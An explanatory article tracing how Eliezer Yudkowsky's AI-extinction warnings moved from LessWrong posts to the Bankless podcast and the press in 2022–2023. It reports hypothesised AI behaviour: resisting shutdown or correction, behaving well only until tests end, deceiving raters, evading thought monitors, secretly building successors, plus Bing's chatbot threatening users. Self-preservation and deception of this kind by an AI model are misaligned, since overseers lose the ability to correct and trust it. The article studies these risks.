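# How Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum warnings about AI reached the mainstream press in 2022 and 2023

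## Who was Eliezer Yudkowsky, and what did the press know of him before 2022?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born in Chicago in 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher who argues that an artificial intelligence much smarter than people would, on the present course, kill everyone. For most of two decades he wrote about the dangers of AI on blogs, in academic collections and on LessWrong, a public web forum he founded in 2009. His argument reached a general audience in early 2023 through a cryptocurrency podcast, an article in TIME magazine and a question at a White House press briefing. Journalists had written about him and his circle before then, but infrequently and sometimes inaccurately.

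Yudkowsky left middle school because of poor health and attended neither high school nor college. In 2000, aged about twenty, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and based in Berkeley, California. The "singularity" is a hoped-for moment when accelerating technology transforms human life altogether. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring it closer, as Hagey (2025) notes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, but later came to think that it would probably be a catastrophe.

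By 2004 Yudkowsky was working on what goals a very powerful machine should have. He proposed that it pursue what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. In 2008 he published two chapters in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed one of them in their undergraduate AI textbook, drawing from it the advice that designers should build in friendliness from the start and assume their own design has flaws. MIRI meanwhile published mathematical papers, including a 2015 paper on "corrigibility", which roughly means that an AI lets its makers correct it. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had started in 2006 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. MIRI turned towards public communication only later.

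His larger following came from blogging. Between 2006 and 2009 he and Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people deceive themselves. LessWrong, which followed in February 2009, offered readers a kind of training, which The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* teasingly described as running new software on brains that evolved for dodging predators. Yudkowsky's more than 300 posts from those years, known to regulars as the Sequences, became an ebook in 2015. He also wrote a long Harry Potter fan fiction that teaches the same lessons through its plot. The readers who gathered around this material, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, are the rationalist community. Their best-known meeting place after LessWrong was Slate Star Codex, a blog that a psychiatrist started in 2013 under the name Scott Alexander.

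### The vocabulary

A newcomer needs four terms to follow the argument over Yudkowsky's warnings.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. It could learn chess, tic-tac-toe and tax law, for example. IBM's chess program, which had only one skill, defeated Garry Kasparov but, as Khatchadourian (2015) remarked in *The Doomsday Invention*, could not have beaten a three-year-old at tic-tac-toe.

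Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that is well beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compares people with gorillas, fellow primates whose survival now depends on what people decide to do with the forests. One route from AGI to superhuman AI is the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which a machine good enough at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs a better one still.

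Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. An example from 1981 shows why this is difficult. Eurisko, a program that taught itself a naval war game, played ten thousand matches and settled on a fleet of thousands of tiny ships that could not move, most of them meant to draw enemy fire. It won a national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Nobody had wanted either strategy, but the rules allowed both. Organisers can change a game's rules afterwards, but the worry is that a superhuman AI would have reasons to prevent such corrections, since being switched off or altered would get in the way of almost any goal it had.

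p(doom) is forum shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. When the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said in 2024 that AI was 99.9% likely to eliminate humanity within a century, he was giving his p(doom). The number is a personal judgement, and two people who both say "10%" may have different disasters and deadlines in mind.

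### Writing for a forum

Some of the trouble described below began with the differences between a LessWrong post and a newspaper article. Anyone can read the forum, and anyone with an account and a little karma (the total of other readers' votes on what they have written) can publish on it. No editor commissions a post or vouches for it, so visitors can't tell from its presence on the site whether other users agree with it. They can get some idea from the votes and comments, but only if they know to look there.

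Posts are long, and their writers assume that readers know the earlier ones. A phrase that looks like plain English may have a fixed meaning from a 2008 essay. Zack Davis, a member of the community, spent years trying to explain it to Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In an August 2025 e-mail to Metz, Davis (2025) apologised for failing to get across the substance of the Sequences and offered to try again.

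A newspaper prints corrections under its own name some time after publication, whereas LessWrong users post objections in the comments below a post, often within hours, and the author may answer them or edit the text. An argument that users have rejected therefore stays up with the rebuttal below it, and anyone who quotes only the post leaves the rebuttal out.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superhuman AI that is benevolent on the whole and wants to have come into existence as early as possible. Such an AI might decide to punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it, because people who foresaw the punishment would get to work. On this reasoning, just reading the argument puts the reader at risk, which is why it is called a "basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Other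 users mostly rejected the argument. One objection, recorded on LessWrong's reference page *Roko's basilisk*, is that the AI would have no real reason to follow through on the threat, because by the time it could punish anyone it would already exist.

Yudkowsky lost his temper. He called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for about five years. He later explained on Reddit that he had not believed the argument, but was shocked that somebody who thought he had found an idea that harmed its readers had immediately published it. He also called his own reaction foolish, and as public relations it plainly was. Forum members usually corrected bad arguments by discussing them, but the ban prevented them from doing so here, and outsiders pieced the story together from fragments.

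The story reached the general press in July 2014, when David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, though he did not establish how many believed in it. Business Insider, among others, gave the moral as advice to help the robots or suffer for it. Roko had argued nearly the reverse, that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed because it might make such threats. When a commenter pointed out that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

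Roko's basilisk was still circulating in 2018, when it came up in gossip about Elon Musk and the musician Grimes. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduced Yudkowsky as the founder of LessWrong and quoted his outburst at Roko, including the capitals. It also said he regarded the post as an "information hazard", which it defined as a risk from spreading true information. A reader could easily conclude that he thought the basilisk was real, which he had denied.

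### The New Yorker, November 2015

Magazine readers met the serious version of the argument through Bostrom, not Yudkowsky. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had become a bestseller, with praise from Musk and Bill Gates, and Khatchadourian profiled him at length for The New Yorker in 2015. The profile covered the intelligence explosion, the difficulty of controlling something smarter than oneself, and the scepticism of most AI researchers, one of whom spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". It also described a meeting in Puerto Rico earlier that year, where researchers and people worried about AI were brought together by the Future of Life Institute, which would play a part again in 2023.

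Khatchadourian doesn't name Yudkowsky in the article. He refers to him only as the "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute, a former member of an online transhumanist discussion group who had published "a stream of literature on the dangers of A.I." But some of the ideas in the profile were Yudkowsky's. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the gap between a village idiot and a genius might be trivial for a machine to cross, so progress could look slow and unalarming until one step before superintelligence. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison, with Einstein as the genius, in one of his 2008 chapters, and Bostrom cites him for it in the book.

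Leaving Yudkowsky out suited Khatchadourian's story, in which ideas from a "half-crazy" corner of the internet became respectable once people with the right jobs took them up. Bostrom complained to Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject. Yudkowsky, an autodidact with a forum and a Harry Potter novel, would have fit awkwardly into that story. Khatchadourian may have omitted him for that reason or merely for length, but either way the profile gave readers no way to connect the argument with Yudkowsky.

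### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

The third case did the most damage to relations between the community and reporters, though Yudkowsky was not its subject. In June 2020 Metz was preparing an article about Slate Star Codex and told its author, Alexander, that the Times would print his real name. Alexander, who was concerned about his patients as well as his readers, deleted the blog in protest. Within a few days more than six thousand people had signed a petition supporting him. In The New Yorker, Lewis-Kraus (2020) listed Steven Pinker, Peter Singer and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among the signatories. In January 2021 Alexander started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and disclosed his surname, Siskind, himself.

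Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared on 13 February 2021. It was about Siskind and the people around his blog, with Yudkowsky's forum as part of the background. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had known Metz from his reporting on quantum computing, wrote in *A grand anticlimax* (Aaronson, 2021) that the article's one thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. The article thus presented the community to Times readers mainly as politically suspect for the opinions it tolerated, and its concern with AI was secondary.

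Siskind, writing as Alexander, called the New York Times piece negative and gave his own side in *Statement on New York Times Article*. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* objected that the paper had refused him the anonymity it had recently granted others, but conceded that anyone could find his name through Google. *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* argued that the article exaggerated the blog's influence. The technology industry had moved left after a decade of Slate Star Codex, so the blog could hardly have been spreading right-wing ideas to much effect. *The Framers and the Framed* pointed out that the disputants were arguing about half a dozen separate questions, including the naming and the article's accuracy, and that some of them had an interest in conflating these. Some commentators who knew the community well did not understand why people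 were upset.

The clearest evidence of how much this damaged the community's trust in reporters comes from Aaronson. Right after publication, he wrote that he would go on talking to journalists, even Metz. By 15 February, in an entry in his *Archive for February, 2021*, he had taken back the part about Metz. But Aaronson is one outspoken person. The petition is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it concerned a blogger's name and many of its signatories had no connection with LessWrong. Nobody seems to have surveyed the community itself. Davis still interviewed Metz in March 2024, warning him at the outset that his questions were critical, and published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. It seems that by 2022 many rationalists expected a reporter from a large newspaper to be hostile, and that some talked to reporters anyway.

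At the start of 2022, someone who followed only the general press could have come across Yudkowsky as the moderator who banned the basilisk, or as a name behind Slate Star Codex. He had more standing among the people building AI. According to Alton, in *The end is nigh*, he had helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder, and Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Little of this had reached newspaper readers. Even in 2025, Davis described the story Metz wanted to tell in his book as one about an "internet ideology that no one has heard of" behind companies that everyone had heard of.

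## What did his LessWrong posts of 2021 and 2022 argue, and who outside the forum noticed?

MIRI had run short of ideas before Yudkowsky published his gloomiest writing. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push it had started in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated this assessment in its 2024 strategy update. Between November 2021 and June 2022 Yudkowsky explained on LessWrong why he thought nobody else was doing much better, first in a set of chat logs, then in an April Fools' Day post and finally in a long numbered list. These posts contain much of what he later told the Bankless podcast and the readers of TIME, along with conditions that a summary can easily leave out.

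### The chat logs

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from invited participants in a private chat. MIRI published a lightly edited transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), keeping the questioners anonymous. When one of them asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were its dictator, he said he didn't know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone, so he thought it sensible to prepare for a miracle.

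MIRI's summary of the chat explains "miracle" as a "positive model violation", meaning that something in Yudkowsky's picture of the world turns out to be wrong in a helpful way. He did not mean an event with almost no chance of happening, though most people would hear it that way.

The transcript also opens with Soares's estimate of around 85% odds of AGI by 2070, which a hurried reader could mistake for Yudkowsky's. The estimate covered only whether AGI would arrive, not whether anyone would survive it.

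The longer series came from a private Discord chatroom where Yudkowsky had argued with researchers from other organisations between September and November. Rob Bensinger edited the logs and posted them in order in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. They appeared on LessWrong, MIRI's blog, the more technical AI Alignment Forum and the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The participants named in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* include Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs were posted, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano, who ran a small alignment research centre. The series ended with an open question-and-answer thread, also called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, in which five of the debaters offered to take questions on 2 March 2022.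 The thread drew 199 comments. So people at the leading laboratories had heard Yudkowsky's case at length, and argued back, a year before newspapers covered it.

His main dispute with Christiano was about speed. Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, were already essentially AGI technology, and that developers would scale them up over the coming decades with gradually and predictably growing effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that once someone worked it out, it would quickly become able to save or destroy the world. If Christiano is right, researchers get years of practice on systems that are each a little more capable than the last, whereas on Yudkowsky's view that practice ends abruptly.

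Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about what kind of machine could help prevent a disaster. Yudkowsky thought it would have to search through possible courses of events and pick the plan that scored best, and that such a machine would be dangerous by default. Soares compared it to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, and so needs ways to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. In this analogy, a person who tries to switch the AI off or change its mind is another obstacle to its plan, so its designers would be asking for a machine that corrects for every obstacle except them. Ngo doubted that this picture helped much in predicting what real systems would do. He expected narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research, and had some hope of training agents on limited tasks with people rating the results.

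Yudkowsky refused to put a date on AGI. In an October dialogue he argued that forecasting methods such as Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimate the computation AGI will need by comparison with brains and evolution, were uninformative. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in December that Cotra had meant her figure as a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky was more willing to make predictions about governments, which he did not expect to prepare for AI, coordinate over it or deal with it competently. Eighteen months later, in TIME, he asked them to do these things.

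### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He began by claiming that humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He wrote that people who believe this have trouble staying motivated, since a chance of survival that rounds to zero still rounds to zero when doubled. He suggested that they aim for humanity to die with a little more dignity.

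Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by humanity's log odds of survival, in a passage quoted in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for Secular Solstice, the rationalist community's winter ceremony. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds is worth one "bit" of dignity. A project that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds and earns about one bit. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% also earns about one bit, because the odds go from even to 2 to 1. About ten bits separate a 0.1% chance from an even one. The advice therefore amounts to working on survival in the ordinary way, but using a measure that still changes noticeably when the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough bits would mean nobody died, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

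He worried that people who can't bear long odds tend to assume some convenient piece of luck and plan as if they already had it, and that others talk themselves into extreme acts because the stakes seem to excuse anything. He argued against both, and said that violent or otherwise drastic schemes mostly wouldn't work. Anyone who wondered in 2023 whether he favoured violence by individuals could have found his answer here.

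The date of the post caused avoidable confusion. A MIRI staff member explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares had checked and endorsed, that the post contained two jokes. The first was the title, since a belief about the odds isn't a strategy and MIRI had not adopted a strategy by that name. The second was the answer to the sixth question at the end, where Yudkowsky half pretends that the whole post is an April Fools' joke. The rest was an honest statement of his views, with some loose wording such as "0%".

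The staff member then addressed what people might take the post to mean. They confirmed that the largest group within MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances very low. They denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, that it required its staff to think in terms of dying with dignity, and that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the danger at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The staff member admitted that five replies can't represent the institute. But three of the five left humanity roughly a one-in-three chance, so "MIRI thinks we are all going to die" would have misreported its staff's opinions, though it was fairly close to Yudkowsky's own.

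Even regular readers had trouble telling whether Yudkowsky meant the post. One complained that it contained jokes about which parts were jokes, and the Solstice speaker did not know how seriously to take it. The best evidence that he meant it is that he had said nearly the same thing, including the word "dignity", in the September chat, when the date gave no reason to think he was joking.

Jeffrey Ladish replied within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted the premise for the sake of argument but objected to the slogan. A web search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, so the phrase suggests accepting death, the opposite of what Yudkowsky was recommending. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could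 still win the game (the "outs") and plays as though one of them will come. Ladish thought the strategy was the same and the mood better. He added in the comments that a leading alignment researcher had told him their motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's habit of declaring every plan hopeless.

Commenters pointed out that this comparison has a weakness, because a card player knows which cards are left in the deck. Somebody who wrongly believes they have found humanity's one remaining out may do something reckless to reach it. Ladish repeated Yudkowsky's view that crazy and violent plans are mostly stupid. That may be enough for a small group of careful people who have read both posts. One commenter worried that most other readers would take the advice sensibly, but that a few who didn't could do harm.

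### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

In the comments on the April post, one user mentioned a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed the reasons for his pessimism, and said they would have given up several months of their life to read it. He published such a list, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), in the first days of June. The copy on MIRI's site, *AGI Ruin* (2022), is dated 10 June. The list has 43 numbered points, and he introduced it as a poorly organised list of rants.

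He wrote it for people who already accepted two ideas. "Orthogonality" is the claim that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so an intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that most goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. He told readers who didn't know these ideas, or didn't see why they were true, to find another introduction. His argument is reconstructed below because his numbering doesn't follow the order of the reasoning.

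Yudkowsky sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI with some channel to the outside world would not need human infrastructure for long. In his example, an AI e-mails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then persuades an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins, which form the beginnings of a microscopic factory. The factory makes machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once. He called this a lower bound on what such an AI could do. Because the scenario is an illustration, doubting the nanotechnology does not by itself refute the argument, though several of his later points rely on the example.

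Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to do better on a score called a loss function. Yudkowsky argues that this produces a system that scores well, but not necessarily one that wants what the score was measuring. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised people only for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting food, sex and company instead, and when they became clever enough to invent contraception, they used it. He also argues that the score itself is unreliable. If people rate the AI's answers, the AI learns what gets high ratings, including the raters' regular mistakes, and a powerful enough AI could get a high rating by deceiving or replacing the raters.

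Yudkowsky expects that, as an AI moves into unfamiliar situations, its abilities will carry over better than its good behaviour. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it has no similar way to correct goals that match the makers' in every training case and differ elsewhere. The makers also can't simply add a willingness to be switched off, because most goals give an AI a reason to keep running (instrumental convergence). MIRI had tried and failed to write down a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down.

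Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger from AI to the need to succeed on the "first critical try," the first time people run a system capable of killing everybody if its goals are wrong. Engineers usually learn from failure, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. He thinks people would work out how to build such a system safely if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky thinks that practising on weaker AI systems can teach researchers something but can't show that a powerful one is safe, because its makers must train it where mistakes are survivable and then rely on that training where a mistake could be fatal. Some problems would appear only once the system was powerful. An AI has no reason to consider overthrowing its makers until it could succeed, and one clever enough to recognise a test may behave well until the test ends. Inspecting a model's internals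 would help if researchers could interpret them, but in 2022 they could not tell from the numbers inside a model whether it was planning to harm them. Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts would also partly teach it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

Yudkowsky argued that a careful laboratory could not prevent disaster by building only weak, harmless systems, or none at all, because others would then build dangerous ones. He guessed that two years after the first organisation could destroy the world, five more would be able to. He therefore thought somebody would have to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the specialised chips on which developers train AI. He expected every pivotal act he knew of to remain too extreme for people to propose in public. If anyone asked how he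 dared suggest burning GPUs, he planned to answer that he didn't advocate it and had picked it as a slight overestimate of the power required.

### What he claimed, and how firmly

A journalist could fairly have reported that Yudkowsky thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He wrote that getting the probability of that outcome noticeably below 1 was too much to ask of existing techniques. He meant literally everyone, and would have counted alignment as a success if there were any survivors. He said he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that anyone who thought he was holding out for perfect or provable safety had failed at reading comprehension.

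His near-certainty applied only to AGI built by methods like the present ones, or by others that people could easily switch to, and not to GPT-3 or any other system then in existence. He denied that alignment was impossible, and imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future that would let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gave no year for AGI. He also wrote that some of his analysis was guaranteed to be mistaken, but that correcting the mistakes would not necessarily make the outlook more hopeful.

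Yudkowsky's position on stopping AI development is the one most likely to surprise readers who first encountered him in TIME. In his June 2022 list, he wrote that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. If all the powerful actors held back together, that would only buy time, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely across the whole Earth. He presented that worldwide halt as an exception that showed how hard stopping would be, and he didn't propose a treaty or a moratorium. Most of the list is about why the technical alternatives would fail too.

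The weakest part of the argument seems to be its evidence. Human evolution is, as Yudkowsky says himself, the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence, and he gives it great weight for that reason. A sceptic can as easily conclude that one case is very little evidence, especially since developers, unlike natural selection, choose what to train on and can inspect the results. Yudkowsky anticipated a version of this objection, but calling it rationalisation, as he did, doesn't answer it.

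Christiano posted the best-known reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", on 19 June. It has since received 889 points on LessWrong. He agreed with much of the list, including that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argued that they could still learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures, and accused Yudkowsky of treating the first-try claim as if it ruled this out. This is the same disagreement as the one over speed in the chat logs, because how much people can learn beforehand depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. The disagreement continues. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, but the article argues that some of the biggest problems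 are far from solved.

### Who else was reading?

On 12 August, members of DeepMind's alignment team posted their opinions of the list's arguments. Scott Alexander had meanwhile written up parts of the 2021 debates for Astral Codex Ten, where people who wouldn't have read the full chat logs could follow them. Both were still writing for readers already interested in the subject.

Evidence from outside the forum is anecdotal. One commenter on the April post said their brother had decided not to concern himself with AGI because Yudkowsky seemed "culty", with Roko's basilisk as a main example. The same commenter knew of someone with great cultural influence who had been curious about the rationalists until a Google researcher linked them with the alt-right, a link the commenter thought false. Both stories are second-hand, but they match the two things the general press had said about the community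 before 2022. Another user replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have been convinced of the problem, which may also be true.

It is unclear how much newspapers and magazines printed about the three posts in 2022. The chat logs were very long and deliberately left raw, and the first paragraphs of *AGI Ruin* turned beginners away, which would have put reporters off. But *AGI Ruin* also describes everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second, an image that needs no technical explanation. The April Fools' framing gave reporters a good reason to avoid the April post, but not the other two, because they would have had to find a comment to learn which half was serious.

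The lack of a news event probably mattered more. All that had happened in June 2022 was that Yudkowsky, after two decades of worrying about AI, had told a forum he was more worried. MIRI was not seeking press coverage either. Its newsletter stopped after July 2022, and when it resumed in April 2024, MIRI (2024) told subscribers that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people quickly tried an AI that could hold a conversation. Yudkowsky's argument had hardly changed since June, but within three months of the release he had an audience for it.

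## How did a cryptocurrency podcast bring the argument to a wider audience?

ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and MIRI has since credited it with sparking much of the public conversation about AI risk. Its success also started a contest between large companies. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Bing's chatbot insulted or threatened some users. On 16 February the New York Times published its columnist Kevin Roose's account of a long conversation in which the chatbot told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

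Newspaper readers could now picture an AI doing things its makers had not intended, without having read anything on LessWrong. Bing was not going to kill anyone, and Yudkowsky did not think ChatGPT would either. Four days after Roose's column, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released an interview with Yudkowsky.

### What the hosts expected

Bankless, a podcast hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, normally covers digital money and how to invest in it. Its first episode about AI, prompted by ChatGPT, was *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a 98-minute interview released on 20 February as episode 159. According to the *Full Transcript* that LessWrong users posted, Adams had read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing and had heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. People in cryptocurrency, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had also given money to MIRI.

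The hosts planned to start with ChatGPT, go on to superintelligence and its dangers, and finish with what AI might mean for cryptocurrency and the metaverse. They planned to ask whether crypto developers were building a financial system that AIs could later use against people. Adams introduced his guest as someone working to ensure that AI doesn't kill everybody, or at least doesn't ban cryptocurrency.

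He then asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said not at all, because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong, or really right. He hoped the technology would go no further and that a ten-year "AI winter", a period when progress and funding dry up, would follow, but he didn't expect this.

The mood changed when Adams asked what it would be like to live alongside a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that people mostly wouldn't get to observe one because they would be dead. Adams laughed and said "What?" When Hoffman later spoke of AIs that might enslave people, Yudkowsky told him they wouldn't, and Adams explained that they would murder people instead.

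After that the hosts mostly looked for ways humanity might survive. Adams asked questions from "the 10-year-old in me", such as why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones, or just agree to be very careful. When they reached the part about cryptocurrency, he said it felt pointless and skipped it. He asked how long humanity had, as a patient might ask a doctor, and whom he should consult for a second opinion. In an introduction recorded afterwards, he told listeners who weren't ready for an existential crisis not to listen. He said he wanted to refute some of what he had heard but didn't know enough to disagree.

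Adams's ignorance of the subject helped Yudkowsky, who could explain himself at length to two people with no theory of their own to defend. It also meant that nobody in the conversation could tell listeners which steps of the argument other researchers reject. Yudkowsky partly made up for this when asked who else to consult. He named Paul Christiano as the person who held a coherent technical view and disagreed with him, and he also suggested Robin Hanson.

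### The argument, spoken

Yudkowsky explained superintelligence to an audience of investors by comparing it to the stock market. Someone with no special knowledge can't expect to beat the market's estimate of what Microsoft shares will cost next week, because the price already reflects what that person knows. The price may be wrong, but the person can't tell in which direction. A chess program such as Stockfish has the same advantage in choosing moves. Its move may not be the best, but a human who substitutes a different one will do worse. A superintelligence, as he defined it, would have this advantage over all of humanity on every subject.

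Hoffman suggested that in that case nobody could know what would happen after such a machine appeared. Yudkowsky disagreed, comparing it to the chess program Stockfish. He can't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but he can predict that it will win. Similarly, he can't say what a superintelligence would do, but he expects it to achieve its goals. He argued that if people were still alive afterwards, the AI would be leaving their atoms and farms in a use it valued less than another it could put them to.

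This assumes that the AI doesn't value people, so the hosts asked why it would hate us. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else." He thought AIs as kind as people, or kinder, were possible in principle, but that nobody knew how to build one on purpose. He also didn't think the difficulty lay in the subtleties of human morality. His test was to have an AI make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. The copying requires technology that people don't have, so the AI must be powerful enough to invent it, and he thought nobody could make an AI that powerful do only what it was asked.

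He again used human evolution as evidence, adding ice cream as a new example alongside contraception. People evolved to like honey and the fat on a cooked gazelle, but ice cream appeals more to the same taste buds because it combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything their ancestors could find. He made what he called a wild guess that an AI trained to predict humans might end up liking little human-like things that are easier to predict than humans.

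He described the disaster much as in *AGI Ruin*, with proteins ordered by mail and everyone falling over dead in the same second. He added that it might begin when a laboratory gets ten times as much money for chips, or finds a better algorithm, and its AI becomes able to write the next AI. If the AI is smart, he said, it would tell no one.

Yudkowsky used the history of AI research to illustrate his point about having only one try, which he had made to alignment researchers in 2022. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, thought ten people could make substantial progress in two months, but it took about seventy years. Yudkowsky thought young fields normally learn that their problems are hard by trying things and failing.

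To explain why companies and governments wouldn't just be careful, Yudkowsky asked the hosts to imagine that anyone could make nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent. The weapons spit out gold, and larger ones spit out more, until one is large enough to set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate how large that is, and some of the chief executives in charge make fun of the idea. Hoffman took this to mean that using ChatGPT too much was dangerous. Yudkowsky corrected him, explaining that running an existing model more often doesn't make it smarter and that the danger lies in building larger ones.

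He again declined to say when this would happen. He said it could take three years or fifteen, but he didn't expect it to take fifty unless an enormous catastrophe came first. He was more specific about warning signs, predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people. This is one of the few claims in the interview that could be proved wrong while people were still alive.

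I think Yudkowsky's argument depends on the chess comparison more than the hosts realised. Stockfish plays on a small board with fixed rules and can see every piece. An AI inventing new biology would have to learn things by experiment, and some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Yudkowsky admitted that chess is a narrow domain, but a listener who accepts the phrase "like Stockfish, at everything" has accepted most of his conclusion.

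### What changed from the 2022 posts

Most obviously, Yudkowsky explained ideas he had previously taken for granted. *AGI Ruin* was written for readers who already knew about orthogonality and instrumental convergence. On Bankless he explained both without naming them. He illustrated the first by describing all possible minds as a giant sphere with humans in one tiny corner, and the second with the remark about atoms. He left out most of the detail about training, such as how an AI might learn its raters' mistakes or behave well only until the test ends. Listeners therefore heard why an AI might want the wrong things but very little about why its makers wouldn't find out in time.

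On the podcast, Yudkowsky talked about going down fighting with dignity, but without the log odds that had defined "dignity" in April 2022. Adams repeated the phrase to describe the stage humanity had reached. Without that measure, it sounds like a brave sort of surrender, as Jeffrey Ladish had warned the slogan would. The April post's argument against violent and drastic schemes didn't come up either.

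Yudkowsky found a plainer way to explain hope than the forum's term "positive model violation". He told Adams that a good outcome would look like him being wrong, and compared this to building a rocket for the first time. The builders will certainly be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel.

Yudkowsky was as pessimistic about governments as he had been in 2022, but he illustrated his view much more vividly. When Hoffman offered him "God mode" for the 2020s, he said he would shut down all the large GPU clusters and put the best scientists on an island to look for a different kind of AI. Adams asked why countries couldn't agree on restrictions. To show how far the world was from such an agreement, Yudkowsky asked how it could ever reach a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons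 against Russia if Russia built too large a GPU cluster. Near the end he said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, and that if there was any hope, he suspected it was technical.

Five weeks later, in TIME, he asked governments for international limits on computing power. The podcast transcript shows that he had already imagined states enforcing such limits by force. But in February he used the idea to argue that politics wouldn't work, and a reader who knows only the article could easily mistake his podcast remarks for the same proposal.

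### How Bankless sold the episode

The title was the hosts' summary, and it left out all of Yudkowsky's conditions. The show notes warned listeners that there was no going back once they dived in. They also said the episode's main claim was that people were "on the cusp" of developing an AI that would destroy humanity, although Yudkowsky had said he didn't know how close it was.

On 21 February the hosts released a 31-minute discussion of the interview, Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023). Such episodes normally went only to paying subscribers, but this one was free because, according to its description, "The fate of humanity might depend on it." The description also included an invitation to subscribe for more.

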